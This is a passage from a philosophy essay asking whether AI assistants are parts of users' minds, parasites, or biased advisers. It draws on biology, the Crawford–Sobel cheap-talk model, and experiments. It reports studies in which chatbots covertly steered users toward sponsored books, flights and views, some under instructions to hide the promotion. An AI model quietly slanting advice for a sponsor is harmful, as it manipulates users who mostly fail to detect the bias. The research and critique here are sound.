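So vulnerability by itself counts against the safety of relying on an assistant, not against its being part of the user's mind. In *Introduction*, which opens a collection on harmful scaffolding, Spurrett, Colombetti and Sutton (2025) take no position on where minds end. Where the mind ends may affect how serious the harm is, but Spurrett points out that more serious harm gives the manipulator no extra benefit, unless he is malicious. A company that earns a commission on a hotel booking gets the same amount whether or not it has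 tampered with part of the customer's mind.

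## The parasite model of coupling

On the parasite model, one side of a coupling gains while the other, which supports it, is left worse off overall. A company that takes a commission for steering a customer to a worse hotel gains at her expense. If its assistant did this often enough that the harm outweighed the help it gave her, one could compare her to an animal with a parasite.

### Costs and benefits to each side

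In everyday use, "symbiosis" suggests that both sides benefit. Anton de Bary, who introduced the term to biology, meant only that organisms of different kinds live together, and his examples included pathogens of plants and animals (Tamarit and Andersson, 2020, *Rethinking microbial symbioses*). Biologists traditionally sort symbioses by their effects (Fukui, 2014, *Evolution of symbiosis with resource allocation from fecundity to survival*). In mutualism, both sides benefit; in commensalism, the symbiont benefits and the host is unaffected; in parasitism, the symbiont benefits and the host is harmed. A pair of species can move between categories when circumstances change.

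Most symbionts bring their hosts some benefits and some costs. *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli* therefore defines a mutualist as a symbiont whose benefits exceed its costs, and a parasite as one whose costs exceed its benefits. By this definition, a parasite can be useful. Suppose an app saves its user five hours a week but takes up seven that she would rather have spent on something else. The five hours are a benefit, but she is still two hours worse off. Biologists measure costs and benefits by survival and offspring. For people and products, we need another measure, such as what the user wants.

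### The cuckoo and the spider's web

A phenotype is what an organism's genes produce, such as its bones, colouring and habits. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins argued that it extends beyond the skin, where biologists had usually taken it to end. He included a beaver's dam and a spider's web because genes influence them and they affect how well those genes spread. Genes can also influence another animal's behaviour. Dawkins's "central theorem", which Spurrett quotes in *The Extended Cuckoo*, is that an animal's behaviour tends to favour the genes "for" that behaviour, whether or not those genes are in that animal's body. Here, a gene "for" a behaviour is any gene that makes the behaviour more likely under typical conditions.

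A cuckoo chick that hatches in a reed warbler's nest throws out the warbler's own eggs and young, so the warbler's feeding benefits the cuckoo's genes. The chick's rapid begging calls may sound like several chicks at once. When researchers in England played recordings of these calls, reed warblers brought more food whatever was in the nest.

A virus that infects spongy moth caterpillars changes their behaviour from inside the body. Healthy caterpillars hide lower down during the day, but infected ones climb to the treetops and die there. Their bodies then liquefy and drip virus onto the leaves below. In 2011 Kelli Hoover and colleagues traced the climbing to a single viral gene, whose product disables a moulting hormone. Caterpillars infected with a virus that lacked the gene died lower down.

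Philosophers who defend extended cognition often cite Dawkins, but they usually choose his example of the spider. Clark, for example, compares people and their tools to a spider and its web. Spurrett finds this one-sided. By his count, *The Extended Phenotype* mentions cuckoos on more than five times as many pages as spider webs, and parasites on more than ten times as many. He accepts the web as an example, but thinks the cuckoo is, if anything, a better one.

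Spurrett's main reason is that an animal that thinks partly outside its head gives parasites more to exploit. Dawkins considered only two routes to a host's behaviour, through its senses or from inside its body. Spurrett adds a third, which is to tamper with the things outside its body that it uses to think. He imagines reed warblers that place a marker in the nest after each feeding trip, stop for the day when there are three, and clear the markers every morning. A cuckoo chick that threw out one marker whenever there was more than one would keep the count from reaching three, and the warbler would go on bringing food. Real ants use scent trails to guide one another to food. A rival could lay a stronger trail that branches off and leads nowhere, and finish the food while the ants followed the false trail.

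The chick can exploit the markers only because they function as the warbler's memory. In Spurrett's examples, parasitism is therefore a hazard for extended minds, not a reason to think that minds don't extend.

### Brown and Brooks on smartphones

The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks think that parasitism does count against extension. They argue for this in *Smartphones: Parts of Our Minds? Or Parasites?* (2025), which they summarise in Open Forum's *The six-legged smart phone* and whose abstract readers discuss on the website frontpage. One can set out their reasoning in five steps:

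1. Nobody designs notebooks, maps and the other standard examples of extended minds to manipulate the people who use them.
2. Companies design some smartphone apps to steer users' attention and behaviour for the companies' benefit, and these apps often thwart what users want.
3. It is not plausible that a part of someone's cognitive system could have a design of that kind.
4. So these apps are not part of the user's mind. They are external to it, though in symbiosis with it.
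5. When such an app benefits its maker at a net cost to the user, the relationship is parasitic.

Downes (2025) describes this as a third option besides the extended mind and the pure parasite, in which phones are "symbiotic partners" that can do good and harm. In ANU's *Smartphones* (2025), a statement from her university, Brown calls only some apps on a phone parasitic, and says that users and phones resemble hosts and parasites "at least some of the time".

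Step 3 is doubtful. One reader on frontpage objected that most people's worst enemy is their own mind. The daughter's guilt about leaving the family shop is a counterexample, since her parents instilled it to keep her from leaving, yet it is part of her mind. Brown and Brooks could answer that a company keeps adjusting an app after the user starts to rely on it, but constant changes count against any resource being part of the mind, whoever benefits from them.

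Step 5 doesn't depend on step 3. An app could harm its user more than it helps her whether or not it is part of her mind, so a reader can reject Brown and Brooks's view of where the mind ends and still accept their account of the harm.

### How mutualists turn into parasites

Brown and Brooks think that people and smartphones began as mutualists. The phone helped its owner find her way and stay in touch, and the maker earned money by selling it. As phones became almost indispensable, some popular apps came to serve app companies and advertisers better than they served users. In Open Forum, Brown and Brooks list lost sleep, weaker offline relationships and mood disorders among the harms, though researchers disagree about how much of this harm is due to phones.

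Similar changes happen in nature, and hosts can sometimes prevent them. On the Great Barrier Reef, cleaner wrasse eat parasites and dead skin from larger fish. Sometimes a wrasse cheats by nipping the fish it is cleaning, and the larger fish may then chase it away or stop visiting. Biologists call this policing, and it works only if the host can detect the exploitation and respond to it.

Phone users can't easily do either. Companies don't advertise the features that keep people scrolling. Brown observes in ANU Reporter's *Is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you* that users feel they are gaining the whole time, because they learn things and hear from friends. Even a user who notices the problem may need her phone to reach her bank or a government office. Brown and Brooks conclude that individual choice isn't enough. They favour collective measures such as Australia's ban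 on social media for children, and limits on addictive features and on the sale of personal data.

Hosts have other defences. *Invisible designers* (Del Giudice, 2019) sorts defences against brain-manipulating parasites into four groups: restricting access to the brain, making manipulation more costly, making the brain's signals more complex, and making the system more robust. A user who turns off notifications restricts access, and a law that fines manipulative companies makes manipulation more costly.

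The user of an AI assistant can often respond to exploitation more easily than a phone owner can, because she can switch to a rival assistant, although she may lose what the first had stored about her. But she will find exploitation harder to detect. A phone owner can see from the clock that she has been scrolling for an hour, while an assistant's user may never learn that there was a slightly better hotel than the one she booked.

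### Mitochondria and transmission

Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with most of its usable energy, descend from free-living bacteria. Frozen Evolution, a website on evolutionary biology, describes these ancestors as parasites, though biologists disagree about that. Today a mitochondrion is as much a part of the cell as the nucleus is. So an outsider can become a part, perhaps even if it began as a parasite.

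Biologists often explain such changes by how a symbiont reaches new hosts. In vertical transmission it passes from parent to offspring, and in horizontal transmission it infects hosts that may be unrelated. Suppose a harmless symbiont would reach its host's four young and one stranger, making five new hosts. If it drained its host to spread, the host would have only two young, but the symbiont would also reach five strangers, making seven new hosts, so selection would favour the harmful symbiont. If the symbiont could not reach strangers, draining the host would leave it with two new hosts instead of four, and selection would favour the harmless one.

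The parasitic barnacle *Sacculina* does not need its host's young to spread. According to Bibliomania's *Chapter-by-Chapter Analysis* of *The Selfish Gene*, it effectively castrates the crab it lives on, so the crab puts the energy it would have spent on reproduction into its own body, which the barnacle feeds on. *The evolution of barriers to exploitation* describes a symbiont that has lost horizontal transmission, and so can spread only through its host's offspring. It is unlikely to regain horizontal transmission, because more mutations can destroy that ability than can restore it. Host and symbiont then go on adapting in ways that benefit each other, and the symbiont may become an organelle, a working part of the cell, as mitochondria did.

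Experimental evidence supports the link between transmission and harm. *Molecular causes of an evolutionary shift along the parasitism–mutualism continuum* (Herrera, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) reports that bacteria living in amoebae became more infectious and more harmful to their hosts when the bacteria had to reach new hosts to survive. But the link has exceptions. *The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits* (Shapiro and Turner, 2014) models cases in which helping the host also helps a symbiont spread horizontally, for instance because hosts choose their partners. In those cases, horizontal transmission can favour mutualism, and vertical transmission can hold it back.

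### Can a parasite be part of its host?

In *This Is My Vision Of "Life"*, Dawkins defines an individual organism as one whose genes all share the same exit route into the future. An ordinary animal body meets this definition, but a cuckoo and a reed warbler together don't, because the cuckoo's genes take a separate route. By the same test, a tapeworm isn't part of the person it lives in.

The evolutionary interests of mitochondria don't perfectly match those of the person they belong to. People inherit mitochondria almost entirely from their mothers, so a mitochondrial mutation that harms only men doesn't directly reduce the mitochondria's chances of being passed on. Yet nobody concludes that a man's mitochondria aren't part of him. So even in organisms, a part's interests don't have to coincide completely with those of the whole.

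Being part of an organism is also different from being part of a mind. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* considers whether people and AI systems could form a new, higher-level unit of selection. Shi (2026) replies in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that even if they acquired some properties of an evolutionary individual, we would still have to ask what would make them a single cognitive individual. Otto's notebook has no genes to pass on, so we can't use Dawkins's test to decide whether it is part of Otto's mind.

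The cuckoo also shows how someone could regard a company as a parasite and still count its AI assistant as part of the user's mind. The cuckoo chick is not part of the warbler, but the warbler's urge to feed it is, even though that urge serves the cuckoo's genes. When an assistant exploits its user, the company gains, so the company corresponds to the cuckoo. Whether the assistant is more like the chick's begging call, which is outside the warbler, or like the urge to feed depends on its role in the user's thinking.

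### What shared fate would mean for an assistant

An assistant that shared its user's fate as closely as a mitochondrion shares its cell's would succeed only when she did. For example, she might own the model and run it on her own computer. Nobody else would earn anything from her conversations or copy what the model learned from her into other people's assistants. If the model stopped helping her, she would delete the only copy. A harmful tendency in the model could not spread to anyone else and would last only as long as she kept the model.

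The company behind a commercial assistant, by contrast, has many users, so if one of them fares badly it loses at most one customer. When it finds that a certain tone keeps some people talking for longer, it can give that tone to everybody, much as a parasite spreads to unrelated hosts. A subscription ties the company's income more closely to whether each user stays, but not to how well she fares.

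Even perfect shared fate might give the user less than she wants. Mitochondria share a body's prospects of reproduction, but a person can have many children and still be miserable. Similarly, an assistant whose survival depended on the user's would have a stake in keeping her alive, but it could still waste her time.

However, a company can have reason to treat its users well without being tied to any one of them. If it wins new customers mainly through recommendations, it gains by helping its existing customers, as in Shapiro and Turner's models of hosts that choose their partners. This incentive works only to the extent that customers can tell whether they are getting good help.

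### Companies do not reproduce

A critic might say that the comparison fails because parasites evolve by reproducing, and companies don't have offspring. Biologists and philosophers disagree about what evolution requires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* explains, Dawkins thought that natural selection needs replicators, which copy themselves, while others think it needs only reproduction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has applied the categories of parasite, commensal and mutualist to memes, which aren't organisms.

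Spurrett avoids the dispute by defining hostility in terms of competing interests of any kind. A company doesn't reproduce, but it can find ways to exploit people by testing its products, which is enough for a coupling to benefit one side at the other's expense.

The objection does weaken predictions about how the coupling will develop. A symbiont confined to one line of hosts often becomes less harmful, because its more harmful variants leave fewer descendants. But a company whose customers can't leave won't necessarily become less harmful to them, and may treat them worse. A company can also change its behavior for reasons that no parasite has, such as a new law or objections from its staff.

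### Users consent and benefit

Another objection is that people choose their assistants and benefit greatly from them, whereas caterpillars don't choose the viruses that infect them. Brown stresses how much smartphones have helped people with disabilities and people with diabetes. These benefits alone don't answer the charge of parasitism, since a parasite can benefit its host as long as it does more harm than good. Consent is a better reply, because if a user knows how an app makes its money and still wants to spend the evening on it, we have little reason to count that evening as a harm to her.

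A user's consent to a product means less once she depends on it. Frozen Evolution describes a genetic element in bacteria that makes two enzymes, one that cuts DNA at certain places and another that protects those places. If a bacterium loses the element, the protection runs out while some of the cutting enzyme remains, and the bacterium may die. Losing the element harms the bacterium, but this doesn't show that acquiring it helped. Similarly, a driver who has forgotten how to read a map would be worse off without her phone tomorrow, though she might have done better never to rely on it. Her refusal to give up the phone is evidence that losing it now would hurt her, but not that she has benefited from relying on it.

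Still, the objection succeeds for many users. Someone who pays a flat fee and gets a day's work done in an hour is better off with the assistant than without it, even if it recommends its developer's other products too readily. Her relationship with the company isn't parasitic, because she gains on balance. Biologists would call it mutualism, but that label doesn't account for recommendations that put the company's interest ahead of hers.

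## The biased adviser model of coupling

In the biased adviser model, the adviser knows more than the person being advised, shares some of their interests, and leans towards its own. A travel agent who works on commission, for example, wants his customers to enjoy their trips, because they may come back, but he would like each of them to book a slightly more expensive hotel than suits them. Most customers are still better off for having asked him. The same could be true of a user whose assistant recommends its developer's products too readily.

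Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a person can learn from a biased adviser who faces no penalty for what he says. They showed that the adviser will in effect report only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

### A travel agent on commission

In the standard example of their model, the hotels in a city run from 0, the cheapest, to 1, the most expensive, and one point on this scale would suit the customer best. The agent knows which point it is, but the customer considers every point equally likely. Her loss is the square of the distance between the hotel she books and the one that would suit her best, so a large mistake is much worse than a small one. The agent's loss is the square of the distance between the hotel she books and the one he would choose for her, which is higher on the scale than her best one by an amount *b*. If *b*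 is 0.05 and a hotel at 0.40 would suit her best, he would like her to book one at 0.45.

If she took his figure as exact, he would say 0.45. If she allowed for this by subtracting 0.05, he would say 0.50, and so on without end, so she can't believe any exact figure. But she can believe rough categories. With *b* = 0.05, the agent can credibly sort hotels into cheap (0 to 0.13), moderate (0.13 to 0.47) and expensive (0.47 to 1). When she hears a category, she books the hotel in the middle of it, at 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. Suppose a hotel at 0.12 would suit her and the agent would prefer 0.17. Saying "moderate" would send her to 0.30, which is further from 0.17 than 0.07 is, so he truthfully says "cheap".

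Each category has to be wider than the one below it by 4*b*, here 0.2, or the agent would gain by exaggerating near the boundary. These increases have to fit on the scale, so the number of categories can't exceed *N*, the largest whole number for which

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With *b* = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so *N* is 3.

The table compares the expected losses of three customers. The first books whatever the agent recommends, the second allows for the agent's bias and learns only the category, and the third ignores the agent and books the hotel at 0.5. The figures leave out the very top of the scale, where the agent has nothing more expensive to offer.

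| Agent's bias (*b*) | Most categories possible | Books what he recommends | Allows for his bias | Ignores him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0025 | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The trusting customer always ends up exactly *b* too high, so she loses *b*². When the bias is small, she does better than the suspicious customer, because precise advice that is slightly too high is more useful than vague advice that is right on average. Trusting the agent is worse than ignoring him only when *b* exceeds about 0.29. By then, a suspicious customer learns nothing from him, since a single category covers every hotel.

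### How trust can enlarge the bias

Applying these results to assistants goes beyond Crawford and Sobel's model, in which the bias is fixed and both sides know it. The calculations suggest that a user can be right to endorse a slanted resource automatically. If the slant is small and constant, checking every recommendation may take more effort than the better decisions would justify, so automatic endorsement, one of the trust-and-glue conditions, needn't be a sign of gullibility.

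But a company can change *b*, for example by signing deals with more expensive hotels. The suspicious customer books a hotel at 0.5 on average however biased the agent is, because she allows for his bias. The trusting customer's average is 0.5 + *b*. So the agent earns extra commission only from people who trust him, which gives him a reason to increase his bias. If he raised it from 0.05 to 0.20, the trusting customer's loss would be sixteen times as large, but she would still be better off than if she had never asked him.

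A company that earns money this way also has a reason to keep its advice good. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI platforms that sell ads and subscriptions, finds that better assistance can make advertising more valuable, although it increases what users lose when ads interfere with the service. An assistant's improvement is therefore no evidence that it is becoming less biased.

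A user can guard against the adviser's bias by finding things out for herself, but doing so may make the adviser's messages less informative. Moreno de Barreda (2010) found this possibility in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, which extended the model to a decision maker with some imperfect information of her own. For example, a customer who has read a few hotel reviews could get vaguer advice than one who hasn't.

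The user of an assistant is usually in a worse position than either customer, because she doesn't know how large the bias is, and perhaps not even its direction, so she can't correct for it.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on whether people notice an AI assistant's bias. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others used an editor in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old, suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Without telling these participants, the researchers had instructed the model to argue to some that social media is good and to the rest that it is bad.

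People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Their opinions also shifted. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant called social media good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Haste explains only part of the effect on the posts. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the effect was smaller but still present among people who spent four to six minutes on the task.

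Participants were less likely to notice the bias when they agreed with it. Of those whose view the assistant contradicted, 30% recognised that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10% of those whose view it supported.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this up in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. Some wrote with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, some wrote alone, and some read a list of the model's arguments before they wrote. The suggestions moved people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who saw suggestions but accepted none.

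The second experiment tested warnings. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people and, weeks later, had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some received biased suggestions, this time from GPT-4. The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. Naaman now asks AI for help only after he has written down his own thoughts.

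In these experiments, researchers deliberately made the biases strong and measured opinions soon after participants finished writing. It is unknown whether the shift lasts, or grows over months of use.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how such suggestions affect writers. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed records of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often appeared before writers had decided what they wanted to say. The writers then judged the suggested idea instead of coming up with their own, and elaborated on it. Topics from the suggestions tended to turn up in the finished essays even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

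### Sponsored books and flights

The writing experiments concern opinions, and no company profited from them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a commercial bias. They randomly marked a fifth of the books in a catalogue of about 5,500 as sponsored, then had 2,012 regular ebook readers choose a book from it. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

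Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The table shows the average score.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
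| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide the promotion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would have produced about 20%, so listing sponsored books first made little difference, but the chatbot's descriptions of them had a large effect. The chatbot described sponsored books at greater length and more warmly, but the best predictors of a sponsored choice were its caveats about the other books and its flat descriptions of them. Outright fabrication was rare, and this kind of bias is hard to catch because every sentence can be true.

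The main problem was that people failed to notice the bias. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly promotional chatbot without labels reported any bias, though about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. The labels and the warning raised the detection score, but sponsored choices fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

It is harder to say whether the promotion harmed anyone. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points in the three groups with a promotional chatbot. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction. But only about a third of participants had kept their book before the disclosure, and a person can prefer a book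 to a dollar without knowing that she would have liked another book better. The researchers also chose the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse on average than the rest, whereas an advertiser may pay to promote a product that people wouldn't otherwise choose.

Wu and colleagues (*Just Ask for a Table*, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants whose operator gently steered them towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the models recommended it. This shows that operators can easily introduce such a bias, but not how many travellers would follow the advice.

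In an earlier experiment, reported in *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot that resembled ChatGPT. It either had no ads, worked products into its answers without saying so, or did this with a label. About half of the people shown labelled ads didn't notice them. When the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, people rated its answers as more credible and helpful with unlabelled ads than without ads, partly because some mistook the advertisers' links for references. One participant asked for a cover letter and got a draft in which the applicant, writing as "I", praised the design program Canva. That participant noticed and objected, but someone less careful would have sent an employer an advertisement as part of her own description of herself.

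All these experiments put the promotion inside the answer. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that ChatGPT's ads appear below the response. The results therefore show how a sponsored assistant could affect its users, but they don't measure the effect of ChatGPT's ads.

### Labels, warnings and second opinions

In a small survey of 48 people, *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) found that 64.6% considered ads in chatbots' answers unacceptable and 4.2% acceptable. Disliking these ads protects people only if they recognise them.

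Labels are the usual remedy, but they seem to affect people's opinions of the assistant more than their choices. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which disclosing an ad made people trust the AI less, because it seemed less neutral. Salvi and colleagues' participants mostly chose sponsored books anyway. So a label could reduce users' trust in the company without protecting them much. If so, honest companies have less reason to use labels, and laws requiring labels will achieve less than their supporters hope.

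A printed notice in Otto's sponsored notebook disclosing the payments would make him check the order of the list only if he took it seriously. Many people in these experiments didn't, or couldn't, act on what they had been told, so automatic endorsement may persist after disclosure far more often than one would expect.

Changing the form of the answer looks more promising. *Just Ask for a Table* tested four requests that a user could add to her question. The most effective, a short request for a table comparing the options, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two of OpenAI's. A table makes it harder to praise one flight and ignore the others. But a user who suspects nothing has no reason to ask for one, and an operator who knew about the technique could try to counter it with instructions to the model.

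Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial objectives and having independent auditors inspect the instructions that companies give their models. Auditors would need to measure how much an answer helps the user separately from how much it helps the advertiser. *LLMAdBench* (2026) describes NaiAD, a dataset with separate measurements of both for 58,999 answers containing ads. Another remedy is to impose legal duties on companies like those of some human advisers.

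### Can an adviser be part of the mind it advises?

The model's calculations give the same results whether the adviser is inside or outside the user's mind. The word "adviser" may suggest that the assistant is outside it, since people normally take advice from somebody else. But Inga's memory is still hers even though it is biased towards the restaurant advertised on the bus posters.

The attitude experiments may not show that an assistant can be part of a person's thinking. Even people who rejected every suggestion moved towards the view in those suggestions, so the assistant influenced them without their endorsement. The posters also influenced Inga without her endorsement, and nobody thinks they are part of her mind.

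Other research suggests that people often trust an AI's judgement only partly. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. This falls short of automatic endorsement, but working with the AI still made people's own judgements more biased.

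The writers whom Bhat and colleagues studied are better candidates for extension, because they built on suggested ideas as they would have built on their own. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo distinguish such exchanges by their "depth", or how finely the contributions of person and machine alternate. In a conversation, each side finishes an utterance before the other responds. Autocomplete contributes in the middle of a sentence, though the alternation is still far coarser than between parts of the brain. By this measure, the bookseller's chatbot remains an ordinary adviser, since the reader hears its recommendation and then makes up her mind, whereas a biased autocomplete takes part while the writer is still deciding what she thinks. Depth doesn't depend on bias, so an unbiased autocomplete would be just as deeply involved.

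### Adviser or parasite

Calling an assistant a parasite requires showing that its user would be better off without it. We instead compare a biased adviser with an assistant that gives the same help without the bias, so a user can benefit from a biased adviser overall and still have a complaint.

An adviser can also become a parasite, as the hotel agent does for the trusting customer when *b* passes 0.29. She may not notice, because the agent sounds no different. None of the experiments shows that a real assistant has reached this point. Salvi and colleagues' participants chose what the sponsor wanted with no measurable loss to themselves, which fits the adviser model better. The result might have been different if the sponsored books had been worse.

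| | Parasite model | Biased adviser model |
|---|---|---|
| Net effect on the user | She is worse off than she would be without the assistant. | She is usually better off than without it, but worse off than with an unbiased one. |
| Detectability | She may notice lost time or money, or find that she does better after a month without it. | She has to know what unbiased advice would have been. Most people in the experiments missed even strong biases. |
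| Remedy | Stop using the assistant, or restrict it by law if people can't easily stop. | Keep using it, but get second opinions and reduce the company's opportunity or reason to bias it. |
| Part of the mind? | Brown and Brooks say no, but harm alone doesn't exclude it. | The bias doesn't settle it. Advice that the user accepts without checking is a better candidate than advice she weighs up. |

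## Mind invasion: how companies shape users' feelings and attention

We can't tell whether an assistant exploits its user or gives her biased advice without knowing what she wants. The parasite model and the biased adviser model both treat her wants as fixed, but months of use may change what she wants, what makes her anxious and what she pays attention to. In *Mind Invasion*, Slaby (2016) uses the title phrase for cases where a social setting reshapes a person's feelings and habits against her earlier inclinations and, in the long run, to her detriment.

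### Tools for feeling

Slaby was responding to philosophers who hold that moods and emotions depend on a person's surroundings, much as thinking does. Colombetti and Krueger, in *Scaffoldings of the affective mind*, apply Sterelny's account of scaffolding to feelings. People play music to get through a workout, or wear bright colours on a rainy day. A woman may fill her handbag with photos, lucky charms and old theatre tickets that comfort her. She relies on the handbag to manage her moods roughly as Otto relies on his notebook to remember, though Colombetti and Krueger leave open whether such things are ever part of a mind.

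They point out that trust means something different here. Otto trusts his notebook to be accurate, whereas someone who puts on a favourite song trusts it to cheer her up. This kind of trust comes in degrees, from things people rely on only occasionally, such as a holiday, to things they are addicted to.

Slaby thinks such examples follow a "user/resource model", in which a person already knows what she wants to do or feel and picks a tool for it. He sees the same pattern in the story of Otto. The model fits the handbag, but it misses cases where the setting has affective habits of its own and draws the person into them.

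Slaby's main example is the corporate workplace. An intern at a large company notices that everyone seems enthusiastic, stays late and jokes easily with senior managers, but rarely disagrees with them. She learns to do the same, partly from small signs of approval and disapproval. Years later, when she has to look after a new intern, she realises how strange it all once seemed to her. She never chose a tool for changing her feelings. He adds that companies often select people whose inclinations and weak spots suit the job, so the new habits may feel comfortable.

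Work email draws office workers' attention even in the evening and at weekends. They check their inboxes partly because a new message is exciting and partly because they fear missing something, and an unanswered message bothers them until they deal with it. People have much less control over the feelings a work phone brings than over those a handbag brings, even though they may carry both everywhere and feel incomplete without them.

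### Persuasion, hostile scaffolding and upbringing

Someone trying to persuade a person usually offers a claim or a reason, which that person can examine and reject. The intern's colleagues never argue that she should answer email at midnight. She sees them do it and feels uneasy when she doesn't, and after a year answering at midnight seems normal.

Hostile scaffolding requires a beneficiary who helped shape it. The employers Slaby describes are such beneficiaries, but his definition of mind invasion doesn't require one. Suppose the staff of a small charity start answering messages at night out of courtesy. Each reply makes the others feel they should do the same, until everyone sleeps badly and the charity's work suffers. This could be mind invasion even though nobody gains from it. Conversely, a slot machine with misleading reels could be hostile scaffolding without mind invasion, because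 it can harm a player on her first visit, before she has formed any habit.

Upbringing also works by habituation, and Slaby concedes that every adult mind is "structurally" invaded, because everyone's feelings and habits come partly from the surrounding culture. But invasion, unlike ordinary upbringing, goes against the person's prior orientation and harms her in the long run. A small child who learns to share has few settled inclinations for the lesson to go against, and sharing usually does her good. The daughter's guilt about leaving the family shop is a borderline case, because it harms her but began before she had plans of her own.

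The definition is hard to apply because invasion can change the standards by which a person judges it. An employee who no longer minds working on Sundays may have discovered that she loves the job or may have lost interest in everything else. Slaby admits that it can be difficult to tell what deserves a person's endorsement from what has been imposed on her. He thinks people can still make some progress by examining their own attachments, though this may be painful.

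### Using a tool and being shaped by it

In *Situated Affectivity and Mind Shaping*, Walter and Stephan (2023) accept that using a resource is fundamentally different from undergoing an invasion. But they argue that philosophers should also consider "mind shaping" that may benefit the person, including changes someone brings about by altering her surroundings or body. They connect mind shaping with situationist research in social psychology, which studies how strongly circumstances affect behaviour.

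Their broader category makes it easier to separate who directs a change from whether the change is good. Suppose a woman who drinks too much joins a support group. She chooses the group for a purpose, but its members then influence her in ways she couldn't have planned. She picks up their habits and starts to dread letting them down. The group has shaped her mind, and she is better off for it. By contrast, someone who takes a sleeping pill every night may use it exactly as she intended and still become dependent on it.

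So the contrast between using a technology and being invaded by it helps describe a stage of someone's relationship with it, but doesn't sort technologies into two kinds. A lonely man may install a companion app to have someone to talk to in the evenings. At that point he fits the user/resource model. If six months later he finds it an effort to see his friends, the app may have changed what he wants, even though he still opens it by choice.

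### LLM "friends" as hostile scaffolds

Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne (2026), in *LLM-"friends" are hostile scaffolds in the age of loneliness*, make a stronger claim about large language models (LLMs) that people use as friends. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An LLM "friend" scaffolds its user's behaviour, both towards it and in the rest of her life.
2. It damages her overall interests. She tends to develop an addictive dependency, risks losing social and moral skills, and is likely to become less motivated to seek out other people.
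3. A company that helped to create and refine the system profits at her expense.
4. So LLM "friends" are hostile scaffolds.

Premise 1 is fairly modest, since almost anyone we talk to every day affects how we deal with other people. Premise 3 is plausible for companion apps. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) describe an "engagement-wellbeing paradox", in which developers can profit by prolonging the loneliness they promise to relieve. Muldoon and Parke accept that a company's interests partly overlap with those of its users, because people pay for a service they value.

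Muldoon and Parke leave general-purpose models out of their analysis because the companies behind them have markedly different financial incentives. A user can treat ChatGPT as a friend, but a flat subscription gives OpenAI little reason to prolong her conversations. Premise 3 is therefore less well supported for general assistants than for products sold as companions.

The argument rests mostly on premise 2, which depends largely on evidence about users. Helton's *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship* (2026) could support part of the premise without such evidence. Helton argues that an LLM can neither care about a person for her own sake nor be cared about in that way, so she thinks some relationships that imitate friendship are bad in themselves. Even if she is right, a relationship that is bad in one respect may be good for a person overall. Her argument also doesn't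 establish whether users become dependent or lose interest in other people.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

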